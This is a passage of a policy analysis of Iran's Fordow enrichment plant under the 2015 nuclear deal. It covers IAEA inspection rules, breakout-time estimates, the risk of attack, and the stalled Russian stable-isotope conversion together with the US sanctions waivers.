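Paragraph 51 gave the IAEA regular access to Fordow for 15 years, every day if it wished. Inspectors were to monitor the isotope production and check that Iran had no undeclared nuclear material or activities there.

Fordow needed its own access clause because Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA ties the frequency of ordinary inspections to the amount of nuclear material at a site. The agreement measures this in "effective kilograms". For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the calculation is

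effective kilograms = mass of uranium in kg × (enrichment)²

with the enrichment as a fraction. All the UF6 that Fordow had enriched up to 20 percent contained about 166 kg of uranium, which comes to 166 × 0.2², or about 6.6 effective kilograms.

If a plant handles more than five effective kilograms a year and enriches uranium above 5 percent, the annual limit on routine inspections is never lower than 450 inspector-days, and the IAEA has to give only 24 hours' notice. At a site with five effective kilograms or less, the IAEA may make one routine inspection a year, with a week's notice. Iran would have put Fordow in the second group by removing its uranium. The IAEA could still have asked for a special inspection, but Iran would have had to agree to access.

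Under the ordinary rules, emptying the plant would have sharply reduced the inspections needed to confirm that it stayed empty. The deal prevented this by requiring daily access. This was also much faster than the deal's procedure for suspicious undeclared sites, where a dispute over access could last 24 days from the agency's first request.

Uranium residue was another difficulty. Some uranium always stays in an enrichment plant's pipes, filters and work areas after the plant shuts down. The IAEA calls this "hold-up" in its glossary and notes that it is difficult to measure. Operators recover some of it when they clean the equipment, but uranium plated onto the walls of fixed piping may stay there until they decommission the plant. Iran was keeping cascades that had probably enriched uranium, so it could not meet a ban that covered every trace of nuclear material.

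Under paragraph 51, the IAEA was therefore to establish a baseline for the uranium left over from past enrichment. If inspectors later found more than that, they would have reason to suspect Iran had brought in new material. Estimates of leftover uranium have large uncertainties, so a baseline could not reveal every small addition. But it did not need to be very precise, because one bomb would have required about 190 kg of UF6 even if Iran had started with uranium already enriched to 19.75 percent, and about 1,100 kg if it had started at 3.67 percent.

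Other terms of the deal helped with routine monitoring. Iran agreed to allow electronic seals that report their status to IAEA inspectors, issue inspectors long-term visas, and accept 130 to 150 designated inspectors across the country. In a February 2016 report, the IAEA estimated that verifying the deal would cost €9.2 million a year. The estimate covered all of Iran's sites and the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access than ordinary safeguards do.

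### What the IAEA verified on 16 January 2016

On Implementation Day, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had met every condition that Annex V set for Fordow. The agency made seven findings.

| Paragraph of Annex I | What the IAEA verified |
|---|---|
| 45 | Iran was not enriching uranium at Fordow or doing related research there |
| 45 | Iran had removed all nuclear material from the plant |
| 46 | Iran had no more than 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges there, all in one wing |
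| 46.1 | Iran had disconnected two cascades that had never held UF6 from the feed header and put their UF6 piping into monitored storage at Fordow |
| 46.2 | Two cascades were idle and two were spinning, and Iran had removed the piping for links between cascades from all four |
| 47.1 | Iran had removed the centrifuges and UF6 piping of the two surplus cascades in the same wing |
| 48.1 | Iran had removed all centrifuges and related enrichment equipment from the other wing, including piping and the feed and withdrawal stations |

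The second finding must be compatible with some residue, since paragraph 51 is based on the assumption that some uranium would remain. The fourth finding is only that Iran had prepared the two cascades for new piping. They could not yet produce isotopes. The agency also confirmed that it had completed arrangements with Iran for all the monitoring in Annex I, including daily access to Fordow.

Iran did most of the dismantling in the nine weeks before Implementation Day. Fordow still had 2,452 centrifuges in mid-November 2015, so Iran removed at least 1,408 in that time, or about 23 a day.

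In its reports of February and May 2016, the IAEA again found 1,044 centrifuges in six cascades, no enrichment and no nuclear material. According to the May report, Iran had moved two IR-1 rotors from storage at Natanz to a declared workshop to test them for isotope production, but the tests had not begun by 8 May.

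## Why did limits on numbers need a separate rule for one site?

The deal's numeric caps gave other governments about a year of warning before Iran could have enough uranium for a bomb. That year was useful only if they could detect the breakout, decide what to do and act successfully before it ended. Fordow is built into a mountain, which makes a military attack less likely to succeed, though it does not shorten the year. A centrifuge there was therefore more dangerous than an identical one at Natanz, even though both would count equally toward a national cap.

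### Time and the chance of success

Olli Heinonen, a former IAEA official, argued in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* that breakout time has to cover both detection and the action needed to bring Iran back into compliance. If Iran broke out openly, he expected the agency to notice within two weeks at worst, and its board to need another week or two to respond formally. If Iran tried to hide its work, inspectors would depend on environmental samples, which pick up traces of uranium from surfaces. The first results would take at least two months, and a second round, with time for Iran's explanations, would take at least another month.

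Iran needed two to three months for a breakout in 2015, so if detection had taken three months, no time would have been left to respond. Under the deal, about nine months would have been left. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* assumed that world powers would struggle to stop a breakout only if it took about four weeks or less. *Evaluating Key Components of a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)* (Albright, 2015) quotes a stricter test from the American negotiator Wendy Sherman, that any breakout had to be "so visible and time-consuming that the attempt would have no chance of success".

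An attempt's chance of success also depended on what other governments could do to stop it. Sanctions work as well against a buried plant as an exposed one, but they are slow, and years of them had not stopped Iran from expanding enrichment. Bombing is faster, but its success depends heavily on the target. In November 2011 Ehud Barak, then Israel's defence minister, warned that Iran was entering a "zone of immunity" by spreading its programme over more sites, and that the chance to stop it by force might pass within nine months. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Israel*, his evidence was that Iran was moving uranium and centrifuges into Fordow.

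The United States had more powerful bombs than Israel, so it could have waited longer to act. In *Options for Targeting Iran's Fordow Nuclear Facility*, CSIS, an American think tank, judged that Israeli bombs could hit the plant's entrances and shallow ventilation systems but probably not destroy it. The United States had a 30,000-pound bomb that only its B-2 bombers could carry, and the Washington Institute reported an assessment that this bomb could reach the centrifuge halls. Moving enrichment from Natanz to Fordow would therefore have left Israel dependent on an American decision. Even American bombs were not certain to destroy the plant. After the strikes of June 2025, Israeli military officials described Fordow as substantially damaged but not destroyed.

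Some American officials thought Barak's deadline too strict. According to the Congressional Research Service, one senior official pointed to other options, such as cutting off Iran's oil revenue or attacking the factories that made centrifuge parts. The United States could also attack the places where Iran would turn the uranium into a weapon. The objection is fair, because a bomb needs more than an enrichment plant. But the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* notes that Iran could more easily hide the work that follows enrichment. Once enough weapons-grade uranium had left Fordow, other governments might not have known what to attack.

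### What 1,044 centrifuges could do

Iran Watch's figure of 0.8 SWU a year for an IR-1 is near the low end of published estimates. Heinonen gives a range of 0.75 to 1 SWU, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran’s Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) uses 0.9 to 1. At 0.9 SWU each, Fordow's 1,044 centrifuges could do about 940 SWU a year and Natanz's 5,060 about 4,550.

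Enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes about 4,700 SWU with tails of 0.4 percent, or 5,400 SWU with tails of 0.3 percent. Heinonen's round figure of 5,000 is in between. The table uses tails of 0.3 percent and assumes that Iran has enough of each starting material.

| Starting material | Work for one bomb | Fordow alone (1,044 IR-1s) | Natanz alone (5,060 IR-1s) | Both plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
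| Natural uranium | 5,400 SWU | 5.7 years | 14 months | 12 months |
| 3.67 percent uranium | 1,900 SWU | 2 years | 5 months | 4 months |
| 19.75 percent uranium | 520 SWU | Under 7 months | 6 weeks | 5 weeks |

With the permitted 300 kg stockpile, the enrichment work required is about 4,400 SWU, which would take Natanz a little under 12 months. The Institute for Science and International Security also gives 12 months for 5,060 centrifuges and the same stockpile. For about 6,000 IR-1s, Albright (2015), in *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, estimated an average of 12 to 14 months and a minimum of 11 to 12.

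For 6,104 machines, the simple formula gives a little under ten months, which is shorter than Albright's minimum. The formula assumes ideal cascades, but those at Natanz were arranged to make low-enriched uranium. The United States could check such figures more directly because it had a cascade of IR-1s on which it tested its assumptions, according to a New York Times report cited in the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020).

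Fordow's machines would have added about a fifth to the capacity at Natanz. Heinonen's range for the IR-1 puts the yearly output of Natanz between about 3,800 and 5,060 SWU, so the uncertainty about Natanz was larger than everything Fordow could contribute. The published estimates above put breakout time at about a year whether they covered 5,060 machines or 6,000. Albright also expected breakout time to fall to nine or ten months if Iran reinstalled stored IR-1s, and said this would not be very significant given all the uncertainties. Enrichment at Fordow would have shortened the time by a similar amount.

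The machines at Fordow would therefore have added little to a national count. Their location would have mattered far more if someone had attacked Natanz. The next table compares the actual deal with two alternatives. It assumes that an attack destroys all the centrifuges at Natanz and none at Fordow, and that Iran still has its permitted stockpile and enough natural uranium.

| Centrifuges enriching uranium | Breakout time before an attack | Capacity left after an attack | Time then needed for one bomb |
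|---|---|---|---|
| 5,060 at Natanz, none at Fordow (the deal) | Just under 12 months | None | Iran must first rebuild |
| 5,060 at Natanz, 1,044 at Fordow | Just under 10 months | 940 SWU a year | 4.7 years |
| 2,084 at Natanz, 2,976 at Fordow | Just under 12 months | 2,680 SWU a year | 20 months |

The first and last rows have the same number of centrifuges and the same breakout time. A national cap of 5,060 would have allowed either arrangement. But in the last row, more than half of Iran's capacity would have survived the loss of Natanz, so Iran could have continued enriching without rebuilding anything.

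The danger would have been greater if Iran had already enriched some uranium before the attack. Iran could have enriched enough uranium for a bomb to nearly 20 percent at Natanz, which is about nine tenths of the work, and then moved it to Fordow. The 1,044 centrifuges there could have finished the enrichment in under seven months, and a full plant could have done so in a little over two. Heinonen warned of a similar approach, in which Iran would make low-enriched uranium at a known plant and finish enriching it at a smaller secret one.

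The ban on nuclear material at Fordow was a major safeguard against a breakout there. Because any UF6 at the site was a violation and inspectors could visit daily, other governments might have learned of a breakout before enrichment started, leaving them nearly the whole breakout time to respond.

### Preventing a second Fordow

A rule that named only Fordow would have left Iran free to build another plant inside another mountain. This was a realistic concern because Iran had told the IAEA in 2009 that Fordow was one of several protected centres. Under paragraph 31 of Annex I, Iran could therefore install centrifuges and related equipment for 15 years only at the places, and only for the activities, named in the deal. Paragraph 72 required all uranium enrichment, including research, to take place at Natanz.

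A centrifuge hall anywhere else would have violated the deal even if its cascades were empty, so inspectors who found one would not have had to prove that Iran meant to make weapons-grade uranium there. Iran also agreed to resume giving early notice of new nuclear facilities, under a rule it had abandoned in 2007.

A government planning a secret plant would ignore these bans, so the deal also covered what such a plant would need. The table lists the main controls in Annex I, as published by the EEAS.

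| What a secret plant would need | Control under the deal | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Existing centrifuges | Continuous monitoring of machines and equipment in storage | January 2031 |
| New centrifuges | An inventory of rotor tubes and bellows, and monitoring of the equipment that makes them | January 2036 |
| Uranium | Monitoring of all uranium ore concentrate, whether mined in Iran or imported, until it reaches a declared conversion plant | January 2041 |

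Iran had to declare where it made rotor tubes, the spinning cylinders of a centrifuge, and bellows, the flexible joints between sections of a rotor. It also had to declare the specialised machines it used to make them. Iran could make only as many centrifuges as the permitted programme required. For the first ten years, the deal allowed it to separate uranium isotopes only with gas centrifuges, so it could not avoid these controls by using lasers or any other method.

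One of the production rules resembled the rule for Fordow. After the tenth year, Iran could make up to 200 complete IR-6s and 200 complete IR-8s, its most advanced model, each year. Until it needed them, it had to store them above ground at Natanz, where they would have been easy to monitor and to attack. After Iran stopped observing the limits, it moved its advanced centrifuge manufacturing and assembly to underground sites. FDD (2024), an American think tank, dates the move to December 2021 and January 2022.

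Albright found a serious gap in these controls. Inspectors could count and number every rotor that Iran declared, but they could not tell whether the declaration was complete. To check, they needed to know how much special steel and carbon fibre Iran had imported, and the deal did not clearly oblige Iran to tell them. Some experts speculated that Iran had made up to 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges, a more advanced model than the IR-1, though it had installed only about 1,200. If the other 1,800 existed, and each could do the 3.7 SWU a year that the Institute for Science and International Security reports, they could have outperformed the entire permitted plant at Natanz and enriched enough natural uranium for a bomb in about ten months.

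### Access to suspect places

The IAEA also needed a way into places that Iran had not declared, and paragraphs 74 to 78 set out a procedure for this. The agency would first explain its concerns and ask Iran for clarification. If it was not satisfied, it could request access in writing, giving its reasons. Iran could then offer another way to resolve the matter, such as providing other evidence.

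If the two sides had not settled the matter within 14 days of the request for access, it went to the Joint Commission. The Commission had up to seven days to advise on what Iran should do, and Iran had three more days to do it, for a total of 24 days. This limit did not include the earlier exchange of questions and explanations, which had no deadline.

Five of the Commission's eight members could decide its advice, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could outvote Iran even if Russia and China sided with it. Annex I gave Iran some protection by requiring that requests respect its sovereignty, not aim to interfere with its military activities, and concern its nuclear obligations. These conditions gave Iran grounds to contest a request it considered a pretext for spying, but they did not put military sites off limits.

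Albright reports that the 24 days were a compromise between Iran, which wanted three months, and governments that wanted a few days at most. The Additional Protocol can require access within 24 hours but provides no immediate consequences if a state refuses. In Albright's view, the deal fixed the enforcement problem but gave Iran too much time.

He was concerned that Iran could clean a site before inspectors arrived, as it had done before. At Kalaye Electric, a secret centrifuge workshop, Iran spent months removing traces of uranium, but inspectors found some in 2003 in a ventilation duct it had forgotten to replace. At Lavizan-Shian, which investigators suspected of housing military nuclear research, Iran demolished the buildings and scraped away the soil, and the IAEA later found no nuclear material.

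Albright thought that Iran could not hide a plant with thousands of centrifuges in 24 days, but might hide one with tens of advanced machines, or a few hundred at most, if it designed the plant for quick removal. The 24-day procedure was therefore fairly strong against a second Fordow of the original size but weaker against a smaller plant with better machines. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that an IR-6 could do about 6.5 SWU a year in a full cascade, so 300 could do about 1,950, twice the capacity of the 1,044 IR-1s at Fordow. With a supply of 19.75 percent uranium, such a plant could have made enough for a bomb in about three months.

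To use a secret plant, Iran would have had to make the IR-6 centrifuges without the monitors noticing and obtain uranium from outside the monitored supply. Each rule had gaps, but Iran would have had to evade several rules at once. Without these controls, closing Fordow to uranium might have encouraged Iran to enrich at a site inspectors did not know about.

### Was the rule redundant or symbolic?

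Critics of the Fordow rule could argue that the caps already made the plant harmless. With the permitted stockpile, its 1,044 centrifuges would have needed almost five years to make enough uranium for one bomb. The Congressional Research Service also noted in 2012 that no NPT member had ever used declared facilities to produce material for nuclear weapons. The Belfer Center's *Uranium* describes such an attempt by Iran as unlikely for a single device, because the IAEA would detect it quickly. American intelligence agencies considered a secret plant a more likely route to a bomb, according to the Arms Control Association.

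Even Robert Einhorn, a former American negotiator who wanted to turn Fordow into a research facility, told Al-Monitor (2014) that "Fordo is hard" but that enrichment capacity was the hardest issue. He was right to rank capacity first, since the caps account for nearly all the increase in breakout time.

Iran was unlikely to break out at a declared plant partly because it expected others to stop it. If Iran had believed its enrichment would survive an attack, it would have had less reason to fear detection. The separate rule for Fordow helped keep the risk of a breakout there low, so that low risk doesn't show the rule was unnecessary.

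The caps were also easier to reverse than they looked. Albright calculated that Iran could cut its breakout time to six or seven months by reinstalling its stored IR-2m centrifuges. He noted that Iran could leave much of the feed and withdrawal equipment in place at Natanz but had to strip the second wing at Fordow more thoroughly. One of the six powers used an installation rate of two cascades a month in its estimates. At that rate, Iran would have needed five months just to refill the ten empty places at Fordow. The site rule therefore made it more likely that any rapid expansion would happen at Natanz, where an attack had a better chance of stopping it.

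The strongest case for a separate rule concerns the years after 2025. The limit of 5,060 centrifuges lasted ten years, but the ban on enrichment at Fordow lasted 15. Under an unpublished plan obtained by the Associated Press, Iran intended to install 2,500 to 3,500 more advanced centrifuges by early 2029. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that these, together with one cascade each of IR-6s and IR-8s, would raise capacity to about 14,600 SWU a year and cut breakout time to four months. If Iran had hidden a breakout for three months, other governments would have had only a month to respond, and they could hardly have risked an attack that might fail. The ban would have kept all those machines out of the mountain at Fordow until January 2031.

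The ban on enrichment at Fordow would have expired after 15 years, along with the caps on enrichment and the stockpile. In June 2015 testimony, Albright warned that Iran could then refill Fordow with centrifuges 10 to 16 times as powerful as the IR-1. The plant could do 25,000 to 40,000 SWU a year and make enough uranium for a bomb within a few weeks. His institute wanted the deal to ban enrichment at Fordow permanently, or at least to allow only IR-1s there. The criticism was sound because the mountain would protect the plant just as well after 15 years, and the centrifuges inside would be much better. The parties may have hoped that relations would improve in the meantime, but the rule did nothing to ensure that.

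The retained centrifuges were at least partly symbolic, since they let Iran say it had not closed the plant, but the ban on uranium had practical value. After the limits lapsed, Iran put its most sensitive enrichment at Fordow. JINSA, an American group that supports close military ties with Israel, attributes that choice to the plant's design. JINSA takes a clear side in this dispute, but its explanation fits Iran's 2009 description of Fordow as a backup for Natanz.

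### Iran's objection

For Iran, this reasoning meant enriching uranium only at sites that others could bomb, the demand Khamenei had ridiculed in 2014. Iran had good reason to fear an attack. Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and was openly discussing strikes on Iran. The Express Tribune's *Why is Iran's Fordow nuclear site in Israel's crosshairs?* links the plant to the 1981 bombing in Iraq.

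A country that fears air strikes has an obvious reason to put even a civilian nuclear plant underground. Yossi Kuperwasser, formerly of Israel's military intelligence, therefore went too far when he told JNS, a news service focused on Israel and Jewish affairs, that only a military nuclear programme could justify a plant like Fordow. His complaint that Iran had not declared Fordow on time is more convincing. The rock would have protected the plant even if inspectors had known about it. Secrecy gave Iran some extra protection from attack, but it also prevented the IAEA from checking what the plant was for.

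The powers could also reply that they were asking for a limited concession. Iran had to keep uranium enrichment, an especially sensitive activity, out of its best-protected plant for 15 years in exchange for sanctions relief. It could keep its other tunnels and its air defences at Natanz. Given Iran's record of late and incomplete declarations, this was a reasonable condition for being allowed to enrich at all.

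Yet the deal gave Iran no guarantee against an attack on Natanz, and Israel was not a party to it. The United States could also withdraw sanctions relief, while Iran would have needed time to rebuild its protected capacity. A promise not to attack plants that inspectors found in compliance would have made the exchange fairer, but Iran would not have felt much safer unless Israel had also made that promise.

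An attack on an exposed plant might also have achieved little. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2012 that most Israeli officials and analysts expected strikes to delay Iran's programme rather than end it. Meir Dagan, a former head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, thought bombing would unite Iranians behind their leaders and give them a justification for rebuilding. The Arms Control Association warned that an attack might push Iran to build nuclear weapons as a deterrent.

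The rule was therefore most useful as a deterrent to breakout. While Iran kept to the deal, Natanz's exposure to attack gave Iran a reason not to enrich further, and no one had to test how well an attack would work. But attacking while Iran was complying would have given it a strong reason to move its centrifuges back underground.

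## How far did the conversion to stable isotopes get?

Iran kept uranium out of Fordow for almost four years, but it never produced stable isotopes there in quantity. The work did not get past trials on a small number of modified IR-1 centrifuges. The two cascades that the deal had assigned to isotopes had still not been modified in November 2019, when Iran brought uranium back to the site.

### Separating other elements in a centrifuge

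Centrifuges work only on gases. Xenon is already a gas, but tellurium is a solid, so operators first have to turn it into tellurium hexafluoride, a compound similar to UF6. A Russian patent, *Method and plant for producing tellurium isotopes* (2002), describes one way to do this, in which operators heat tellurium to 100–300°C in a reactor and circulate fluorine through it. They condense the resulting hexafluoride in a tank, feed it to a chain of centrifuges and collect the fractions enriched in different isotopes. Fluorine has only one natural isotope, so any difference in mass between the molecules comes from the tellurium.

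The cascade also needs a different layout. Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, and a uranium cascade only has to move the lighter one towards one end. Xenon has nine natural isotopes and tellurium has eight. The lightest collects at one end and the heaviest at the other, but an isotope in the middle needs at least two rounds of separation, one to remove everything heavier and one to remove everything lighter. Buyers usually want small amounts at high purity, so stable-isotope cascades tend to have many stages with few machines in each.

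Xenon and tellurium isotopes are mostly raw materials for medicine. Hospitals use radioactive forms of iodine, some of which manufacturers make by bombarding enriched xenon or tellurium in a reactor or particle accelerator. The Russian company that worked at Fordow named the two elements but not the specific isotopes. The table gives three likely candidates.

| Isotope | Share of the natural element | Place in order of mass | Medical use |
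|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-124 | 0.1 percent | Lightest of nine | Making iodine-123 for thyroid scans |
| Tellurium-124 | 5 percent | Fourth lightest of eight | Making iodine-123 and iodine-124 for scans |
| Tellurium-130 | 34 percent | Heaviest of eight | Making iodine-131 to treat thyroid disease |

Traces of uranium can ruin such a product. Leaked UF6 reacts with moisture in the air to form fine particles of a uranium compound, which can settle on equipment. If contaminated xenon or tellurium went into a reactor, some of the uranium atoms would split and add unwanted radioactive material.

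The IR-1 could probably separate stable isotopes, but it was poorly suited to commercial production because it had little separating power and broke down often. In two reports covering less than six months of 2016, the IAEA recorded that Iran took 144 IR-1s out of storage to replace damaged or failed ones among the 5,060 at Natanz. At that rate, the 348 isotope machines at Fordow would have needed about 20 replacements a year. Iran had plenty of spares, but frequent repairs are a nuisance in a process that depends on purity.

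Iran would also have faced strong competitors. TVEL, the fuel subsidiary of the Russian state company Rosatom, has 40 percent of the world market in stable isotopes and a range of 107 isotopes of 21 elements, according to Rosatom's corporate profile *TVEL Turns Twenty-Five*. In 2020, when a barrel of oil cost $30 to $40, Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that some stable isotopes were worth about $140,000 a gram, according to Iran Watch's *Ceremonies for the Construction of the Stable Isotopes Second Phase Production* (2020). But he did not say that Fordow's isotopes would fetch that much, and isotopes at such prices generally sell in tiny quantities. Supplying Iranian hospitals and laboratories was a more realistic aim than exporting.

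### From two test machines to ten

Russia initially expected quick results. In April 2016 its ambassador to the IAEA, Vladimir Voronkov, said, according to the Financial Tribune, that the isotopes had been chosen and that production could start in 2018. In late May, Rosatom and Iran were still negotiating a contract for preliminary research.

On 31 May Salehi announced that Fordow was being restructured. According to Nuclear Engineering International, he said the IR-1s would have to be modified and the site needed housing for engineers and some auxiliary buildings, which he expected within a year.

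The first tests were very small. On 7 June Iran began testing the two rotors it had moved from Natanz to a workshop. On 13 August it took two IR-1s out of the cascades at Fordow, modified them and installed them separately in the same wing for what it called initial research. In November the IAEA still found only those two machines set apart for isotope work.

Rosatom and Iran's atomic energy organisation signed their contract in Moscow on 19 January 2017. World Nuclear News' *Russia and Iran forge closer ties* names the signatories as Nikolay Spassky, a deputy head of Rosatom, and Behrouz Kamalvandi, a deputy head and spokesman of the Iranian organisation. The contract covered only "pre-design work" on modifying the two cascades, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The Financial Tribune's *Iran Joins Elite Heavy Isotope Producers* reported that Kamalvandi told Iranian media the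 contract made Iran the fourth producer of stable isotopes, after Russia, the United States and the European company Urenco. His claim was premature, since a design contract could not give Iran a working plant.

TVEL began its work that year. In September 2017 Iran gave the IAEA an updated design that included a research set-up with room for 16 IR-1s. On 30 October inspectors confirmed that ten machines had been installed separately for this research. Albright and Stricker (2017), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Eighth Iran Nuclear Deal Report*, described this as preparation for isotope production. The ten machines were about 3 percent of the number the deal allowed for isotopes.

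Officials continued to describe the project as a success. Russia said in an August 2018 statement that Rosatom was successfully converting the two cascades (Iran Watch, *Press Release on the Progress of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, 2018). A year later, Salehi said at a ceremony at Fordow that cooperation with Russia and EU members was "going well". Neither statement included an output figure.

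Salehi reported more progress on new buildings, according to Iran Watch's *Construction of the National Research Center for Stable Isotopes Separation-Applications Development* (2019). He said Iran had added about 16,000 square metres of buildings at the site in four years, including a materials centre that served industry in general and an unfinished vacuum centre. The ceremony marked the start of a 5,000-square-metre centre for stable isotopes, with eight workshops and eight laboratories. Salehi wanted it to use other separation methods too, including chemical exchange and distillation. If his figures are right, Iran was making real progress towards a research centre at Fordow, although most of this work did not involve converting centrifuges.

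The best evidence on the cascades is the IAEA's report of 7 November 2019. Two cascades had been spinning without uranium since Implementation Day, and Iran had just connected a cylinder of UF6 to feed them. Two more were idle. The IAEA wrote that the remaining two "are to be modified for the production of stable isotopes" and "remained unchanged".

TVEL later said that it had been modifying the two cascades since 2017. This is consistent with the inspectors' finding if TVEL's work was mainly design and tests on the separate machines. Salehi's remarks in September 2020 support this reading. He described the first phase, carried out with Russia, as a feasibility study with tellurium and xenon in IR-1s, and said that Iran was still enriching the two elements only as a pilot project. He also said the cooperation with Russia was "at the laboratory level", according to *AEOI Chief* (2020), a report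 by Iran's state news agency, IRNA.

The trials may well have produced small samples. Khlopkov refers to isotope production starting several years after the first consultations. He could mean such trials, but he cannot mean that the two full cascades were running before November 2019.

### Permission from Washington

From late 2018 the Russian work also depended on US permission. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, and that November his administration restored sanctions on companies that dealt with Iran's nuclear programme. Foreign companies working at Fordow now needed a waiver, a temporary promise that the US government would not penalise them.

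The State Department issued the first waivers on 5 November 2018, for 180 days. It allowed existing projects at Fordow, Arak and the Bushehr power plant to continue "under the strictest scrutiny", according to Iran Watch's *Constraining Iran's Nuclear Program*, but refused waivers for any new civil nuclear project. That refusal probably ruled out foreign help with new research facilities at Fordow, such as the accelerators proposed in Annex III.

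In the Washington Institute's *Renewing Iran Sanctions Waivers*, Patrick Clawson complained that the US government had published none of the waivers, so companies could find out what the waivers covered only from the State Department. He saw value in modifying Fordow and in giving Iranian nuclear scientists "something innocent to do", but he distrusted unrestricted waivers. In January 2019 Salehi had admitted that Iran secretly bought duplicate tubes for the Arak reactor during the nuclear talks. Clawson wanted published terms, inspections of how Iran used the equipment it received, and penalties for misuse.

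The unclear terms slowed the work at Arak. The Chinese company rebuilding the reactor reportedly found the American guidance vague, and Iran complained about the pace, according to the Arms Control Association's *Renewing Waivers for Nuclear Projects with Iran Serves U.S. Interests* (2019). The association wanted the Fordow waiver renewed because a regular Russian presence, alongside the inspectors, would make it harder for Iran to return to enrichment unnoticed. It also pointed out that the deal required Russia to work with Iran on the isotope cascades, so without a waiver Russia would have to break the deal or risk sanctions.

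Jarrett Blanc, who had coordinated the deal's implementation at the State Department under Obama, doubted that the threat was credible. In *Waivers for Civil Nuclear Cooperation with Iran are a No-Brainer*, Blanc (2019) argued that the United States would probably not dare to sanction Rosatom because it relied on the company for nuclear safety and security projects around the world. But he warned that Iran might return Fordow to "more threatening uses" if its partners could not work there.

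On 3 May 2019 the administration renewed the Fordow waiver for only 90 days and reserved the right to end it at any time. Its fact sheet, printed in The Iran Primer's *U.S. Tightens Nuclear Restrictions on Iran*, said the modifications would help ensure that Iran no longer used the site for enrichment. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the U.S. Moves on JCPOA Nonproliferation Project Waivers* objected that nobody could finish such projects in 90 days, and that companies might slow down or stop for fear that Washington would not renew the waivers again.

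The administration renewed the Fordow waiver for another 90 days on 31 July, according to The Iran Primer's *U.S. Renews Nuclear Sanctions Waivers*. Two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Tom Cotton, wanted the nuclear sanctions waivers revoked and singled out the one for Fordow. They argued that the waivers gave Iran access to technology it could use for weapons, according to The Business Standard's *US extends Iran nuke sanctions waivers but hits FM*. Their concern had some basis, because engineers who learn to run centrifuges for xenon gain experience useful for enriching uranium. But Iran had been enriching uranium for years and could hardly have learned much about weapons from trials on ten IR-1s.

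Washington renewed the waivers for another 90 days on 31 October. On 18 November, after Iran had announced that it would enrich at Fordow, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said he would end the Fordow waiver on 15 December. In *Secretary Michael R. Pompeo Remarks to the Press (Excerpts)* (2019), he called the plant a bunker built for secret enrichment and said Iran had no legitimate reason to resume enrichment there. The waivers for the other projects lasted longer, and Washington ended those that stemmed from the deal in May 2020, according to The Iran Primer's *U.S. Ends Sanctions Waivers for Iran Nuclear Projects*.

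Pompeo's decision is understandable, since the United States had permitted the work in order to keep enrichment out of Fordow. But it penalised the Russian engineers' project for the Iranian government's actions, and it gave Iran no reason to remove the uranium.

### TVEL stops work

TVEL suspended its work on 5 December 2019, ten days before the waiver was due to end. Iran had begun feeding UF6 into two cascades in the same room as those meant for isotopes. According to World Nuclear News' *Russia suspends Fordow project in Iran*, TVEL said that air and equipment in the room were exposed to traces of UF6, which would make the isotopes unfit for medical use. TVEL called continuing the project "technologically impossible" for the time being.

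This argument depended on the shared room. Zelenogorsk shows that one site can hold both uranium and stable isotopes if operators keep them properly apart, but Fordow's six remaining cascades were all in one wing.

TVEL said it would resume work only if Iran stopped and dismantled the cascades that were newly enriching uranium at Fordow and thoroughly cleaned the premises and equipment. This condition went further than the deal, which had let Iran keep those cascades in place as long as they held no uranium.

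American pressure was almost certainly a second reason. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that Russia was suspending its participation to study the possible effects of the American measures, but was not ending the project. TVEL had a sufficient technical reason to stop, but it waited a month after the uranium arrived and stopped shortly before its legal protection ran out, which suggests that the sanctions influenced the timing.

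Iran accepted that handling uranium and stable isotopes in one hall was a technical problem, and Kamalvandi said that his organisation had discussed it with Rosatom, according to Iran Watch's *Mr. Kamalvandi Offers Explanation on Stable Isotopes Project Implementation* (2019). But he said that Iran could continue the isotope work without the Russians, though "politically speaking" it would be better if they stayed. In remarks quoted by Crisis Group, he was confident that Rosatom would not abandon its projects in Iran over American sanctions, because it was also building two reactors at Bushehr.

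The work with Russia had not resumed by July 2020. Iran's ambassador in Moscow, Kazem Jalali, said that month that it was on the agenda but that the necessary conditions did not yet exist, according to Interfax's *Iranian ambassador notes absence of conditions to resume stable isotope work*.

That September Iran began what it called the second phase of the project, an isotope complex of about 7,000 square metres at Fordow. Salehi hoped to have it working on an industrial scale within two years. He said that Iranian specialists had designed the isotope cascades and written the software, including one program of 300,000 lines. The same week, however, he told IRNA that 1,044 centrifuges at Fordow were enriching uranium. The deal had let Iran keep only that many IR-1s there, including those reserved for isotopes, so at most a few other machines could have been available for the isotope pilot.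 Iran also no longer had clean cascades, so any later attempt to make medical isotopes would have required a difficult clean-up or new machines.

### Explaining the slow pace

Technical difficulty accounts for some of the delay. The engineers had to adapt an old uranium centrifuge to much lighter gases, and it made sense to test two machines before converting 348. But the method was well established in Russia, and Voronkov had thought production at Fordow could start within two years. Even allowing for caution, Iran was slow to take more than a year to go from two test machines to ten.

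American sanctions cannot explain the slow start. The United States stayed in the deal for 28 months after Implementation Day, and in that time the project produced a design contract and a small research set-up. From November 2018, the short-term, unpublished waivers may have discouraged TVEL from ordering equipment or sending more staff. There is good evidence that this happened to the Chinese company at Arak, but the evidence for Fordow is weaker. Salehi was still praising the cooperation at Fordow in August 2019, though he had political reasons to do so.

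Commercial demand was probably too weak to speed up the project. TVEL already sold a wide range of isotopes from its own plants, so it had little use for a small supplier at Fordow and some reason not to create a competitor. Russia's main interest at Fordow was diplomatic. It had promised to help carry out the deal, and a modest, slow project was enough to keep that promise.

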